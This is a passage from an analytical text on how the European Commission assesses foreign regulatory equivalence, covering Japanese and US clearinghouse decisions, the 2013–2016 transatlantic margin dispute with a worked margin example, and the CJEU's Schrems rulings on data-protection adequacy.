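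### The decision on Japanese clearinghouses

The Commission's 2014 decision on Japan went through each stage of the procedure. The Commission had asked ESMA for technical advice on several countries, and in July 2013 it extended the deadline. Michel Barnier (2013), the EU commissioner for financial services, explained the next steps in a letter that Japan's Financial Services Agency (2013) published. ESMA would supply the technical analysis, but the Commission would make the decision. The Commission would take an "outcome based approach" and did not intend "to conduct a rule-by-rule comparison". Barnier's staff would work with the Japanese agency to make sure they understood Japan's system.

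ESMA delivered its advice on 1 September 2013 and a supplement the following January. It found several differences between Japanese and EU law and proposed equivalence on certain conditions. According to the bankers' group IBA Japan, the conditions included requirements on the default fund, a pool of members' money that covers losses if one of them fails, and on the default waterfall, the order in which a clearinghouse draws on its resources.

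In December 2013, between ESMA's two documents, the Japanese agency published detailed guidelines on supervising clearinghouses. The Commission later relied on them, so part of the regime it found equivalent did not exist when ESMA first advised it. A pending assessment gives a foreign regulator a reason to fill gaps, although Japan may have had other reasons to write the guidelines.

Before the Commission can adopt a decision of this kind, a committee of member-state representatives must approve the draft by vote. The European Parliament can send observers but has no formal role. The Commission adopted the *Commission Implementing Decision of 30 October 2014* in line with the committee's opinion and published it the next day, almost fourteen months after ESMA's first advice. By 2019 the Commission was also generally giving the public 30 days to comment on its drafts.

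The Commission defined the outcome it wanted more concretely than the CFTC or the SEC had. It said Japanese clearinghouses should not expose EU clearing members and trading venues to "a higher level of risk" than EU clearinghouses could. This is an effect that someone could, in principle, try to measure.

The Commission still had to address the differences ESMA had found. Japanese statute sets broad principles, and each clearinghouse writes detailed internal rules, which the Financial Services Agency must approve. Approved rules are binding, and the agency can order improvements or withdraw the licence of a clearinghouse that breaks them. The Commission therefore counted the internal rules as part of the Japanese legal regime and, with them included, found the regime equivalent without conditions.

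In assessing risk, the Commission discussed only one standard in any detail, the "cover 2" principle. This requires a clearinghouse to have enough resources to survive the default of the two members to which it has the largest exposures, in extreme but plausible market conditions. Japan applied the principle to clearinghouses handling more than 95 per cent of the volume cleared there, and the Commission did not say what standard applied to the rest. It covered initial margin, collateral, governance, business continuity and several other subjects in one sentence, concluding that the Japanese requirements "deliver substantial results equivalent" to EMIR's.

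The decision contains no estimate of the risk at a Japanese or an EU clearinghouse. It also doesn't list the differences identified in ESMA's advice or explain why each was acceptable. Like the US agencies, the Commission judged the behaviour that the rules required, although it had defined the outcome as an effect. It described the Japanese agency's supervisory procedures and powers but gave no figures on how often the agency had used them.

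### What "conditional equivalence" meant

ESMA (2013) proposed conditional equivalence for several parts of the US and Japanese regimes. The clearest example is its advice on US clearinghouses, which Hamilton's *ESMA advises European Commission that U.S. Derivatives Regulatory Regime is Broadly Equivalent* (2013) summarises.

ESMA asked, "from a holistic perspective", whether the US regime was capable of meeting EMIR's objectives. It concluded that supervision was effective, but that the regime was broadly equivalent only for clearinghouses that adopted binding internal rules in the areas where ESMA had identified a need for them. Taken together, those rules would have to be broadly equivalent to EMIR's. A clearinghouse that later changed its rules and no longer met this standard would lose its recognition.

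Such a condition moves part of the assessment from the country to the firm. Two clearinghouses under the same US law could get different results if their internal rules differ. This makes some sense because an EU bank's risk depends on what its clearinghouse does, including any steps beyond the legal minimum. But the foreign regime has not passed on its own, a point Better Markets later made about the SEC's conditional orders.

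ESMA also looked at matters that a comparison of legal texts would miss. It was concerned that the SEC and the CFTC did not have enough secure funding to commit to long-term projects such as new market surveillance systems. It also found that US law provided an equivalent system for access by foreign clearinghouses, but that US authorities did not use it on a long-term basis. In practice, they required foreign clearinghouses to come under direct US jurisdiction and follow two sets of rules. ESMA reported this practice to the Commission as a departure from EMIR's approach.

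It is tempting to describe ESMA's method as rule-by-rule work with an outcomes-based conclusion, and for the most part that seems right. Its advice on privately negotiated Japanese derivatives, which the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2019/684* (2019) recounts, went duty by duty. ESMA found no legally binding Japanese requirements on any of the following:

- confirming trades on time
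- reconciling, compressing or valuing portfolios
- resolving disputes
- exchanging collateral

Even so, ESMA put Japan's regime for reducing the risks of uncleared trades on its list for conditional equivalence. According to Shearman & Sterling's *ESMA Advice on Third-Country Equivalence Under EMIR* (2013), the condition was that market participants agree to apply European standards "where higher". If Japan had no matching duty, firms would have to apply the EU duty itself, so they would gain little from the finding. Although ESMA's conclusion was about objectives, its conditions brought back much of the detail of the EU rules.

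The Commission was free to depart from this advice. It did not find Japan equivalent on margin until April 2019, after taking account of regulatory changes since 2013. It attached conditions to its 2016 decision on US clearinghouses, which followed a long dispute over margin. Both decisions state that they rest on more than a comparison of legal requirements.

### Closer scrutiny of larger markets

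The Commission first explained comprehensively how equivalence works in its 2017 staff paper. According to the paper, the Commission assesses results and does not look for "word-for-word sameness of legal texts". It may focus on a country's regulatory objectives and outcomes rather than its technical solutions. The Commission added in the 2019 communication that foreign regimes must ensure the EU's outcomes "in full".

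How much evidence the Commission asks for depends on the country. It first identifies the risks that greater exposure to the country would create for the EU's financial system, then applies the legal criteria in proportion to those risks. It therefore examines more closely the "high-impact" countries, for which EU firms are likely to use an equivalence decision intensively, and may want stronger assurances that they can deliver the required outcome.

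This makes sense as risk management, because a mistake about a minor market harms the EU much less than a mistake about London or New York. It also means that two countries with identical laws could get different results. Mondaq's *Update on Third Country Equivalence Under EMIR* explains that clearinghouses with larger volumes in larger markets need more rigorous risk controls. ESMA wrote that the Commission imposed conditions for major gaps that it could not neglect "on the basis of proportionality considerations". The Commission can therefore overlook a gap in a small market's rules that it would require a large market to fill.

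The whole-regime language of the two papers is hard to reconcile with this. If the Commission requires a country to achieve the EU's outcomes in full, the country's size should affect only how carefully the Commission checks. In practice, size also seems to affect how large a shortfall the Commission accepts.

EU legislators have since written the distinction into law. If a country's investment firms are likely to provide services that are systemically important to the EU, the Commission can find that country equivalent only after a "detailed and granular assessment". A 2019 amendment to EMIR also created a category, Tier 2, for foreign clearinghouses that are systemically important to the EU or likely to become so. Tier 2 clearinghouses must comply with EMIR itself, even when the Commission has found their home country equivalent.

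### A second assessment for Tier 2 clearinghouses

A Tier 2 clearinghouse can ask ESMA to accept compliance with its home rules as compliance with EMIR. EU law calls this comparable compliance. It is close to US substituted compliance, and the Commission said in its original proposal that comparable compliance reflected a similar system used by the US authorities.

ESMA described its proposed method in 2019 as "outcome-based (though on a requirement-by-requirement basis)". It had four steps:

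1. Match the foreign requirements with EMIR's and identify gaps.
2. Pick out the foreign requirements that are equal to EMIR's or at least as strict.
3. For those that differ, ask whether they substantially achieve the same regulatory objective and reflect the EU's interests.
4. Decide which EMIR requirements the clearinghouse can meet through its home rules.

This combines the two methods sensibly, since the assessor uses the quick comparison where it gives a clear answer and considers purpose only for the remaining rules. In ESMA's example, EMIR requires a clearinghouse to hold capital of €7.5 million or the sum of several risk-based amounts, whichever is higher. ESMA would accept a foreign rule that divided up the risks differently, provided the clearinghouse always held enough capital to cover EMIR's total.

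The method was stricter for a list of core provisions, where ESMA wanted foreign rules to be at least as strict as the EU's. A different route to the same objective would not have been enough by itself. If a foreign rule was similar but sometimes weaker, the clearinghouse would have to adopt the EMIR requirement as a minimum.

Clearinghouses and other respondents from the UK and non-EU countries objected that assessing rules one requirement at a time was the opposite of an outcomes-based approach. ESMA, which had made much the same complaint about the CFTC in 2013, replied, correctly, that the two can be combined. It also offered to consider several foreign provisions together against one EMIR requirement if the clearinghouse identified them and explained why they were enough. Some respondents wanted ESMA to rely on the Commission's equivalence decision instead. ESMA answered that every recognised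 clearinghouse comes from an equivalent country, so all of them would pass automatically and the second assessment would have no purpose.

In the *Commission Delegated Regulation* of 14 July 2020, the Commission departed from ESMA's advice. It considered three options: ESMA's requirement-by-requirement analysis, automatic acceptance based on international principles and existing equivalence decisions, and a middle course. It chose the middle course, under which ESMA takes the equivalence decision into account and assesses whether complying with the home rules satisfies EMIR. The Commission also stopped using EMIR requirements as minimums, because critics feared these minimums would displace home-country law.

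The Commission's option and ESMA's are fairly similar, despite the argument about them. Under the Commission's, ESMA still has to compare a clearinghouse's compliance with particular EMIR requirements. The main difference is that the clearinghouse doesn't have to add the EU rule when the foreign rule achieves the objective but isn't always as strict.

### Decisions up to 2026

The Commission had adopted 212 equivalence decisions by February 2017, covering 32 jurisdictions. Japan had the most, with 17, followed by the United States and Canada with 16 each. By July 2019 the total was over 280. These figures count all decisions adopted, including some that have since ended. In July 2019, for example, the Commission repealed its decisions on credit rating agencies for five countries that had not updated their laws to match stricter EU rules. The Commission's online list, last updated in December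 2025, groups decisions under eleven laws but doesn't give a total.

Several recent decisions renew or extend earlier ones. In 2024 the Commission renewed "provisional" equivalence for the insurance solvency rules of the United States, and in 2025 it did the same for Brazil, Japan and Mexico. In 2025 it also published decisions on financial benchmarks, company audits and UK clearinghouses.

EMIR alone has several equivalence provisions, and the Commission has used them at different times for the same country. It found Japan equivalent on clearinghouses in 2014, on exchanges in December 2016 (European Commission, *EMIR equivalence decisions*, 2023) and on margin in 2019. One of these provisions, Article 13, covers duties on the two parties to a trade. According to the law firm A&O Shearman's guide to recent changes in EMIR, Article 13 now matters only for rules that reduce the risks of uncleared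 trades, including margin.

### Discretion and its critics

A country that meets all the legal criteria has no right to a positive decision, or even to an assessment. The Commission describes equivalence as a "unilateral and discretionary act" that it can withdraw at any time. Besides the legal criteria, it considers the benefits to EU firms, how the other country treats those firms, and EU policy on sanctions, tax and money laundering.

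The UK is the best test of how much this discretion matters, because its rules were easy to compare with the EU's. When the UK left the EU, it copied the relevant parts of EMIR into its own law, and the Bank of England continued to supervise the clearinghouses. The European Commission found in *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2025/215* (2025) that the UK met all three conditions of Article 25. It had doubts about the third, because a temporary UK regime gave the Bank of England wide powers to withdraw recognition from foreign clearinghouses. Either a rule-by-rule or an outcomes-based assessor would have found the UK's clearinghouse rules equivalent.

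Yet the decision expires on 30 June 2028. It is the third in a row with a time limit, while the Japanese decision has no end date. The Commission set the limit mainly because one UK clearinghouse handles more than 90 per cent of cleared euro interest-rate derivatives traded off exchanges, and it wants EU firms to rely on that clearinghouse less. A new EU law requires the firms concerned to hold active accounts at EU clearinghouses and clear some of their trades there, and the three years give that law time to take effect. ESMA's review of the results was due by 25 June 2026, and the Commission's report within six months after that.

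The concern about concentration is reasonable, because a clearinghouse that handles nearly the whole market could do great damage if it failed, however good its rules are. But the concern is about the EU's dependence on London, and stricter UK law would do little to reduce it.

Foreign governments and financial firms have asked for more transparent, predictable and consistent decisions. The Commission conceded some of this criticism in a 2017 paper, which says the equivalence provisions "are not always coherent" on whether to examine supervision as closely as rules. The provisions also differ on the role of ESMA and its sister agencies for banking and insurance.

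In its defence, the Commission argues that each provision serves the purposes of its own law and that countries pose very different risks. By 2019 it had concluded that a uniform process would be "extremely difficult" to implement. It had also concluded that policymakers and stakeholders accepted some variety if the Commission followed common principles, such as proportionality and transparency. It cited practical improvements too, including clearer information for foreign authorities at the start of an assessment.

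This answers part of the criticism well. A decision about accounting standards has little in common with one about clearinghouses, and applying the same test to both would probably make each decision worse. But the answer doesn't explain why supervision should get less attention under some laws than others, since an unenforced rule is of little use under any of them.

The Commission's defence of its wider discretion is less convincing. It says that considerations such as sanctions and tax policy indicate "the amount of risk to the financial stability" or the need to protect people in the EU. That is plausible for money laundering but hard to argue for some other foreign-policy goals. A government may have good reasons to use market access as leverage, but those reasons don't show whether a foreign rule achieves the same result. A positive EU finding is therefore some evidence that a country's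 regulation is good, but a missing or short-lived one may have had little to do with the country's rules.

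## The US–EU dispute over clearinghouse margin, 2013–2016

ESMA gave the Commission its conditional advice on US clearinghouses in September 2013, but the Commission did not adopt a decision on the CFTC's regime until March 2016. Meanwhile, the two sides argued about whether US clearinghouses collected enough collateral and how far the CFTC would defer to European regulators in return. Because collateral is measured in money, part of the dispute could be examined with calculations from real trading positions.

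### Clearinghouses, margin and recognition

After two firms agree a trade, a clearinghouse replaces their contract with two new ones, becoming the buyer to the seller and the seller to the buyer. If one firm fails, the clearinghouse still owes the other its money. Only clearing members, mostly banks and brokers, deal with the clearinghouse directly, and everyone else trades as a client of a member. By May 2015, about 75 per cent of transactions in the markets the CFTC oversees went through clearinghouses, up from 15 per cent in December 2007, according to the agency's chairman (Massad, 2015, *Testimony of Chairman Timothy G. Massad before the U.S. Senate Committee*).

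A clearinghouse normally has a sale to match every purchase, so its contracts balance. When a member defaults, the clearinghouse is left with one side of that member's trades and has to close them out while prices move. Initial margin is the collateral it collects beforehand to cover losses during that time. The amount depends on how long the clearinghouse assumes the close-out will take, which regulators call the liquidation period. If the margin runs out, an EU clearinghouse uses the defaulter's contribution to the default fund, then some of its own money, and then the other members' contributions.

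ESMA's recognition gives a non-EU clearinghouse access to EU clearing members and trading venues. It also gives the clearinghouse "qualifying" status under EU bank capital rules, so EU banks need less capital against their exposures to it (Shearman & Sterling, *Extension of Transitional Provisions for Exposure to CCPs Formally Announced*). Gibson Dunn (2016) wrote that without an equivalence decision, US clearinghouses could not have cleared privately negotiated derivatives in Europe, and EU firms would probably have stopped using them to avoid the higher capital requirements. A failure to agree would therefore have hurt European banks as well as American clearinghouses.

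### From the 2013 advice to the 2016 agreement

ESMA had proposed conditional equivalence for the clearinghouse regimes of Hong Kong, Japan, Singapore and the United States, and unconditional equivalence for those of Australia and Switzerland. According to Private Banker International, it based these proposals on a factual assessment of each country's rules, but also considered the possible consequences for the stability and protection of EU firms and investors.

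The Commission dealt with other countries first. In June 2014, Barnier announced that he would shortly propose equivalence decisions for Japan, Singapore, Australia, Hong Kong and India (Barnier, *Statement by Commissioner Barnier on Global Derivatives Regulation*, 2014). He expected the United States to follow. Regulation Tomorrow's *Michel Barnier statement on global derivatives regulation* (2014) summarises the terms: the two sides would agree on outcomes-based assessments and align key aspects of their margin requirements, and the CFTC would defer to strong foreign rules such as the EU's. In May, CFTC commissioner Scott O'Malia had written to Barnier urging him to find the US regime equivalent (Center for Financial Stability, *EU Commissioner Barnier to Accept Clearing Rules from Five Countries Outside EU*).

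In October the Commission approved Australia, Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore. Three of the four had received the same kind of conditional advice as the United States.

Meanwhile the Commission kept postponing the higher capital charges. It moved the deadline from December 2014 to 15 June 2015 (Agence Europe, *Exposure to third-country CCPs*, 2014) and then to 15 December 2015 (Global Custodian, 2015). In the *Joint Statement of CFTC Chairman Timothy Massad and European Commissioner Jonathan Hill* (2015), Hill, who had taken over from Barnier, and Massad called their talks on deference "mutually satisfactory" and aimed to settle on an approach by the summer.

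They missed that target and announced an agreement on 10 February 2016. The EU's first clearing requirements for interest-rate derivatives were due to take effect on 21 June, and the statement in the CFTC's *The U.S. Commodity Futures Trading Commission and the European Commission* (2016) indicates that EU firms could use unrecognised US clearinghouses for these trades only until then. The European Commission adopted its decision on 15 March, and the CFTC voted on its own decision the next day. FIA (2016) reports that the European Commission published a further decision in July that found US futures exchanges equivalent.

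### One day gross or two days net

The dispute was mainly about futures and similar exchange-traded contracts. For interest-rate swaps, both sides already assumed a liquidation period of five days.

US rules required margin on futures to cover price moves over at least one day, and EU rules required at least two. A longer period means more margin, because prices can move further. But the CFTC also required clearinghouses to collect client margin gross, so a clearing member had to pass on the full margin for each client. EU rules allowed a member to net one client's bet on a rising price against another's bet on a falling one and post margin only on the difference.

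A simplified example shows how these two differences interact. Suppose one day's margin on a contract is 100. If daily price changes are independent, the likely size of a move grows with the square root of time, so two days' margin is 100 × √2, or about 141. Client A is long 10 contracts and gains if the price rises. Client B is short 8 and gains if the price falls. Their clearing member also holds 10 contracts for itself.

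| Account | US method | EU method |
|---|---|---|
| Clients A and B | 18 contracts × 100 = 1,800 | 2 contracts × 141.4 = about 283 |
| Member's own position | 10 contracts × 100 = 1,000 | 10 contracts × 141.4 = about 1,414 |

Under the US method, the clearinghouse holds over six times as much client margin as under the EU method. The EU method requires about 41 per cent more margin for the member's own position, so neither method is always stricter.

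Which method requires more client margin also depends on how much the clients' positions offset each other. If client B were short only 1 contract, the US method would require 1,100 and the EU method about 1,273. In this simple model, the EU method requires more whenever the smaller side, long or short, is less than about 17 per cent of the larger.

European clearinghouses could also choose to collect client margin gross, but they still had to assume a two-day liquidation period. In the first example, such a clearinghouse would have had to collect about 2,546 from A and B, compared with 1,800 at an American competitor.

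### What each side argued

According to Massad, the Commission told the CFTC that US margin methods were inferior to European ones and created an unacceptable risk for Europe. The arithmetic supports the Commission on a clearing member's own positions, since one day's margin may not be enough if the close-out takes two days. The Commission also worried that firms would move their trades to whichever clearinghouse asked for less collateral, a concern partly about safety and partly about European clearinghouses losing business.

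In response, CFTC staff calculated what each of the nine largest clearing members of one US clearinghouse would have had to post under both methods on seven days. These members accounted for about 80 per cent of the clearinghouse's customer margin. For every member on every day, one-day gross margin was at least 160 per cent of two-day net margin, and it was as high as 421 per cent. For the nine members combined, it was more than two and a half times as high, Global Custodian reports. The CFTC then looked at two more clearinghouses and found larger differences.

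These ratios are lower than in the invented example because the real clients' positions offset each other less. In the simple model, they imply that the smaller side is roughly 39 to 71 per cent of the larger one. The EU method is stricter only when that figure is below 17 per cent.

This is good evidence on client accounts, even though the CFTC had an interest in the answer and seven days is a short period. But it only compares how much collateral each method collects. Judging whether either amount would have been enough would require comparing it with the losses from closing out the positions in a bad market. The figures also leave out members' own accounts, where the US rule requires less.

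ESMA took up the client question in August 2015 in its *Review of Article 26 of RTS No 153/2013* (2015). It asked for views and figures on its assumption that one-day gross margin "would generally be higher" than two-day net margin. The reply from EACH, an association of European clearinghouses, reproduces the question. The qualifier "generally" was needed because the assumption fails when a member's clients are nearly all on the same side of the market. In December ESMA proposed to let EU clearinghouses use a one-day margin period for futures and securities in client accounts with gross margin, according to Mondo Visione's *ESMA Consults On Margin Period Of Risk For CCPs’ Client Accounts* (2015).

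Two trade associations, FIA and ISDA (2016), replied that regulation should not prescribe one standard for each element of a clearinghouse's margin calculation. This is a strong form of the outcomes-based position, because it leaves the clearinghouse free to choose its own combination of liquidation period, netting and other settings. But a supervisor would then need some other way to decide whether the total margin is enough.

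### Outcomes and matching in the settlement

In *Statement of Chairman Timothy Massad Regarding Common Approach for Transatlantic CCPs*, which announced the agreement, Massad (2016) said that US rules typically produced more margin for customers' accounts, while certain EU standards produced more for members' own accounts. The agreement largely follows this division between customer and member accounts.

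Under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Decision (EU) 2016/377* (2016), a US clearinghouse can qualify for recognition only if its internal rules meet three conditions:

- For members' own positions in exchange-traded derivatives, initial margin assumes a liquidation period of two days.
- For all derivatives, the clearinghouse has a measure to keep margin from falling too low in calm markets and then jumping in a crisis. The measure must be equivalent to one of three EU options: a buffer of at least 25 per cent that the clearinghouse can use up when margin is rising sharply, a weight of at least 25 per cent for data from stressed periods, or a floor based on ten years of price volatility.
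- The clearinghouse has enough pre-funded resources to meet the "cover 2" standard for the default of two members. It must also allow for other firms in the same groups failing at the same time.

All three conditions take their content from EU law. The second leaves some choice, but only because EU law already offers three measures to choose from.

The table sets these beside the other main findings, including those the CFTC made about EU rules in its matching determination.

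| Who decided | Subject | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commission | Client margin on futures | Accepted one day, gross | Outcome |
| Commission | Cash and other liquid resources | Accepted a different US approach | Outcome |
| Commission | Members' own futures positions | Required two days | Matching |
| Commission | Swings in margin | Required an equivalent of one of three EU measures | Matching, with a choice |
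| Commission | Resources to survive defaults | Required cover for two members | Matching |
| Commission | Certain US farm contracts | Exempted from the margin conditions | Low risk to the EU |
| CFTC | Margin for customers of US brokers | Kept gross collection | Matching |
| CFTC | Most rules on resources, risk, settlement and default | Accepted EU rules | Similar provisions and aims |

On client margin, the European Commission reasoned that gross collection "compensates for the difference in the liquidation period". This is a fairly pure outcomes-based finding, because it lets a stronger US rule make up for a weaker one. However, the Commission gave no figures, and gross collection would not make up the difference if a member's clients all held similar positions.

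The Commission did not let the extra client margin make up for the shortfall in members' own accounts. If it had added the two together in the simplified example, the US method would have produced the higher total, 2,800 against about 1,697, and the first condition would have been unnecessary. Keeping the accounts separate makes sense because ESMA's guidance, which the CFTC quotes in its determination, prevents a clearinghouse from using surplus client margin to cover losses on a defaulting member's own account.

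The Commission insisted on the two-member standard for the resources that absorb losses, but not for liquid resources, which let a clearinghouse make payments on time. For those, US rules required enough to cover only the largest member's default, plus procedures for any further shortfall, and the Commission accepted this as delivering an equivalent outcome. This difference in treatment is harder to explain. The Commission may have thought that a clearinghouse with sound assets can borrow cash more easily than it can find new money after a loss, but the decision doesn't give that reason.

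The rules also differ on privately negotiated derivatives, for which the EU requires margin to cover losses with 99.5 per cent confidence and the CFTC requires at least 99 per cent. In its decision, the Commission neither set a condition to address this difference nor explained why it was acceptable.

The Commission based the farm exemption on a third kind of reasoning. It found that the risk to EU members was negligible because certain US agricultural contracts mostly serve American businesses with few links to the rest of the financial system. The joint statement in February also mentioned the contracts' importance to American farmers and ranchers, which has no bearing on risk in Europe. A contract loses the exemption if most of the trades cleared in it are for EU firms and an EU clearinghouse also offers to clear it. The first condition concerns Europe's exposure, but the second looks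 more like protection for European clearinghouses.

The conditions did not require a change to US law because the Commission, as it did for Japan, counted a clearinghouse's approved internal rules as part of the legal regime. ESMA had to check that each applicant's rules included the new terms. Only clearinghouses that US authorities had designated as systemically important, or that had opted into the same stricter standards, could apply. The Commission therefore approved only part of the CFTC's regime, with additions.

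### The CFTC's side of the bargain

For its part, the CFTC unanimously approved a comparability determination that let EU clearinghouses registered with it follow many EU rules instead of US ones (CFTC 2016).

The CFTC judged requirements one at a time, as it had for swap dealers in 2013. It compared selected provisions on financial resources, risk management, settlement, and default procedures. It found most of them comparable, but made no finding on several others, such as the duty to have a written default management plan. Clearinghouses still had to send the CFTC quarterly financial reports, though they could use international accounting standards.

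The CFTC also kept its gross margin rule for customers of futures commission merchants, the US-registered brokers that clear trades for clients. An outcomes-based assessor could have made the same exception, because the CFTC's own figures showed that the EU method collected less from clients, although the exception looks less generous than the European Commission's treatment of US client margin. The CFTC did not apply the rule to customers who cleared through other firms, citing comity, or respect for another country's authority.

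Elsewhere the CFTC found the EU's risk rules comparable despite a weakness. It noted that the EU's treatment of a clearing member's affiliates "potentially exposes customers to proprietary trading losses", meaning losses from trading on the firm's own behalf.

### Why agreement took so long

In *Statement of CFTC Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo* (2016), Giancarlo supported the result but blamed the delay on both sides having "insisted on a line-by-line rule analysis" when they should have taken a flexible, outcomes-based approach. The CFTC's determination and the three EU conditions fit his description, but the finding on client margin does not. An outcomes-based approach also would not have removed the disagreement about members' own accounts, where the US rule produced less margin.

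Bargaining over who would regulate European clearinghouses probably caused more of the delay, at least until spring 2015. The CFTC required foreign clearinghouses with substantial US business to register with it. One European clearinghouse, registered since 2001, handled about 85 per cent of swaps clearing. According to Massad, the Europeans initially wanted their clearinghouses exempt from all US standards, including those that protect US customers if a US clearing firm goes bankrupt. The CFTC refused, and the two sides eventually agreed to keep dual registration and add substituted compliance.

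In Massad's account, the Commission then told the CFTC it still could not find the US regime equivalent because of margin. Barnier had already named margin among his terms in June 2014, so the objection was older than this account suggests. He had asked the CFTC for deference at the same time, so the Commission was linking its assessment of US rules to a concession on European ones. EMIR allowed this because its tests for equivalence included how a country recognizes foreign clearinghouses.

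The quick approval of Hong Kong, Japan and Singapore also suggests that the content of ESMA's advice was not the main obstacle. US clearinghouses mattered more to EU firms, so the Commission had reason to examine them more closely, but also more to gain from a bargain. The repeated extensions gave both sides less reason to hurry.

From spring 2015 the technical disagreement mattered more, but the two sides could have narrowed it sooner by agreeing on what counted as an equivalent outcome. The CFTC compared the total margin collected from clients, while the European Commission focused on the liquidation period. The eventual answer depended on assessing clients' and members' accounts separately. The CFTC's calculation needed only seven days of data, and its staff could probably have done a similar one in 2013.

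By July 2015, O'Malia had left the CFTC to run the swaps association ISDA. That month he suggested that regulators immediately recognise any clearinghouse that met the international principles, instead of arguing over gross and net margin, according to The OTC Space's *Testimony of ISDA CEO Scott O’Malia Before the US House of Representatives* (2015). The CFTC did something similar later that year when it exempted clearinghouses in Australia, Japan, South Korea and Hong Kong from registration, though they could not clear for US customers. Because the US and EU regimes both already followed the principles, O'Malia's approach would have let trade continue without settling how much margin was enough. The February agreement called for more detailed principles.

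### The arrangement in 2026

The 2016 decision has no end date. A separate decision, European Commission (2021), covers clearinghouses regulated by the SEC and again treats their approved internal rules as binding law. The Tier 2 regime for systemically important clearinghouses applies in addition to both decisions.

A recent amendment to EMIR requires EU clearing members and clients to report each year on their activity at recognised foreign clearinghouses. In August 2026, ESMA was consulting on the content and format of those reports in its *Consultation Paper on EMIR Article 7d* (2026).

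## The "essentially equivalent" test in EU data protection

The European Commission also assesses foreign privacy law, but with much less freedom than it has in finance. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, companies can send personal data out of the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway) only on certain conditions. The simplest route is an adequacy decision, the Commission's finding that a country's law protects personal data adequately. Companies can then send data there without further authorisation.

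The Commission has made such a finding for the United States three times, each time only for organisations that sign up to a set of privacy principles. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, struck down the first two. An appeal about the third is pending there.

### Schrems I and the meaning of "adequate"

The first adequacy finding for the US, in 2000, rested on a scheme called Safe Harbour. US companies certified to the Department of Commerce that they followed the scheme's principles, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) could act against companies that broke this commitment. By September 2013, 3,246 companies had joined. US national security and law enforcement requirements took precedence over the principles.

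Maximillian Schrems, an Austrian Facebook user, complained to the Irish data protection regulator in June 2013, after Edward Snowden's disclosures about US surveillance. Facebook's Irish subsidiary contracted with European users and sent their data to the United States. The regulator rejected the complaint, and Schrems challenged the rejection in the Irish High Court, which referred the matter to the CJEU.

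EU law required "adequate" protection but didn't define it. The CJEU defined it in *Schrems* (2015), usually called Schrems I. A foreign country's protection need not be identical to the EU's, but it must in fact be "essentially equivalent", since companies could otherwise escape EU law by sending data abroad. The country may use different means if they prove effective in practice. The Commission therefore has to examine both the country's rules and the practice meant to ensure compliance with them.

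The "essentially equivalent" test is outcomes-based, and the outcome the CJEU had in mind is the protection a person can actually rely on. That protection depends on what authorities may do and what happens when they break the rules. The requirement that protection be "effective in practice" is not quite a demand for measured effects, since the CJEU said that an interference with privacy exists whether or not the person has suffered any harm from it.

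In Schrems I, the CJEU struck down the Safe Harbour decision because the Commission had never found that US law ensured adequate protection. The court did not itself rule that US law was inadequate, though people often describe the case that way. The Commission's decision contained nothing about legal limits on state surveillance or remedies against it, so the court saw no need to examine the Safe Harbour principles themselves. The court also noted the Commission's 2013 reports, which had concluded that US authorities could use transferred data beyond what was strictly necessary and that the people concerned had no redress.

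Missing findings were therefore enough to invalidate the decision. The Commission's 2014 decision on Japanese clearinghouses, which covered margin, collateral and governance in a single sentence, would have been hard to defend under that standard.

### What the Commission has to examine

Article 45 of the GDPR now lists what the Commission must consider. The list includes the rule of law, the country's data protection rules, public authorities' access to data, individuals' enforceable rights, independent supervisory authorities and international commitments. Guidance called the *Adequacy Referential*, which the EU's data protection authorities revised in 2018 and the European Data Protection Board later endorsed, turns this into a working checklist:

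- **Content principles.** Organisations need a lawful reason to use data, must keep to the purpose they collected it for, and must not keep it longer than necessary. They must also keep it secure, tell people what they do with it, let people see and correct it, and protect it if they pass it on to another country.
- **Enforcement.** An independent authority supervises compliance, and organisations can show that they comply.
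- **Redress.** Individuals can pursue complaints and obtain compensation where appropriate.
- **Government access.** Clear and accessible rules limit access to what is necessary and proportionate, an independent body oversees it, and individuals have an effective remedy.

According to the guidance, the aim is to establish the core requirements of EU law in the foreign system, without mirroring the legislation point by point.

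The last item has no real counterpart in the financial assessments. The CFTC and the SEC asked whether a foreign authority could control its firms. The Commission also has to ask whether the foreign state itself endangers the people the rules protect, and both of its decisions on the US failed on that question.

### Schrems II: surveillance powers and the ombudsperson

In 2016 the Commission adopted a second US decision, based on the Privacy Shield. Unlike the first, it contained findings on surveillance and remedies that the CJEU could review. Schrems had revised his complaint, and the Irish courts referred the case to the CJEU again. The CJEU decided it in *Data Protection Commissioner v Facebook Ireland Ltd, Maximillian Schrems* (2020), known as Schrems II.

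The CJEU examined two sources of US surveillance power. Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act lets agencies obtain the communications of non-Americans abroad with the help of US companies. A special US court approved the surveillance programmes each year, but not the individual targets. The CJEU found that the statute set no limits on this power and gave non-Americans no guarantees. Executive Order 12333 allowed agencies to collect data on its way to the United States, for example from undersea cables, without judicial review. A 2014 presidential directive restrained both kinds of surveillance somewhat, but still permitted bulk collection and gave individuals no rights they could enforce in court.

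EU law requires any intrusion on privacy to be proportionate, that is, limited to what is strictly necessary. The judges concluded that the US programmes did not meet that requirement.

The CJEU then considered redress. The Privacy Shield offered Europeans an ombudsperson, a senior State Department official who would look into complaints about surveillance. The Secretary of State appointed the ombudsperson, who reported to the Secretary and had no particular protection against dismissal. Nothing showed that the ombudsperson could give the intelligence agencies binding orders. The EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees an effective remedy before an independent tribunal, and the ombudsperson did not provide this. The court struck down the Privacy Shield decision with immediate effect.

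The judges reached this result by examining legal powers and institutional arrangements. They didn't rely on figures for how many Europeans the agencies had watched or on how the ombudsperson had handled complaints.

### How one missing safeguard can decide the outcome

The Commission let gross collection of client margin make up for a shorter liquidation period at US clearinghouses. One could fairly ask why strong US rules on data security, for example, couldn't also make up for a weak ombudsperson.

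Suppose a country requires better encryption than the EU does and fines careless companies twice as much, but gives foreigners no way to challenge surveillance by its intelligence agencies. A foreigner whose messages an agency held unlawfully would have no legal remedy, and the encryption rules wouldn't help because the agency would already have the messages. An assessor who added up all the protections might still find more protection there than in the EU.

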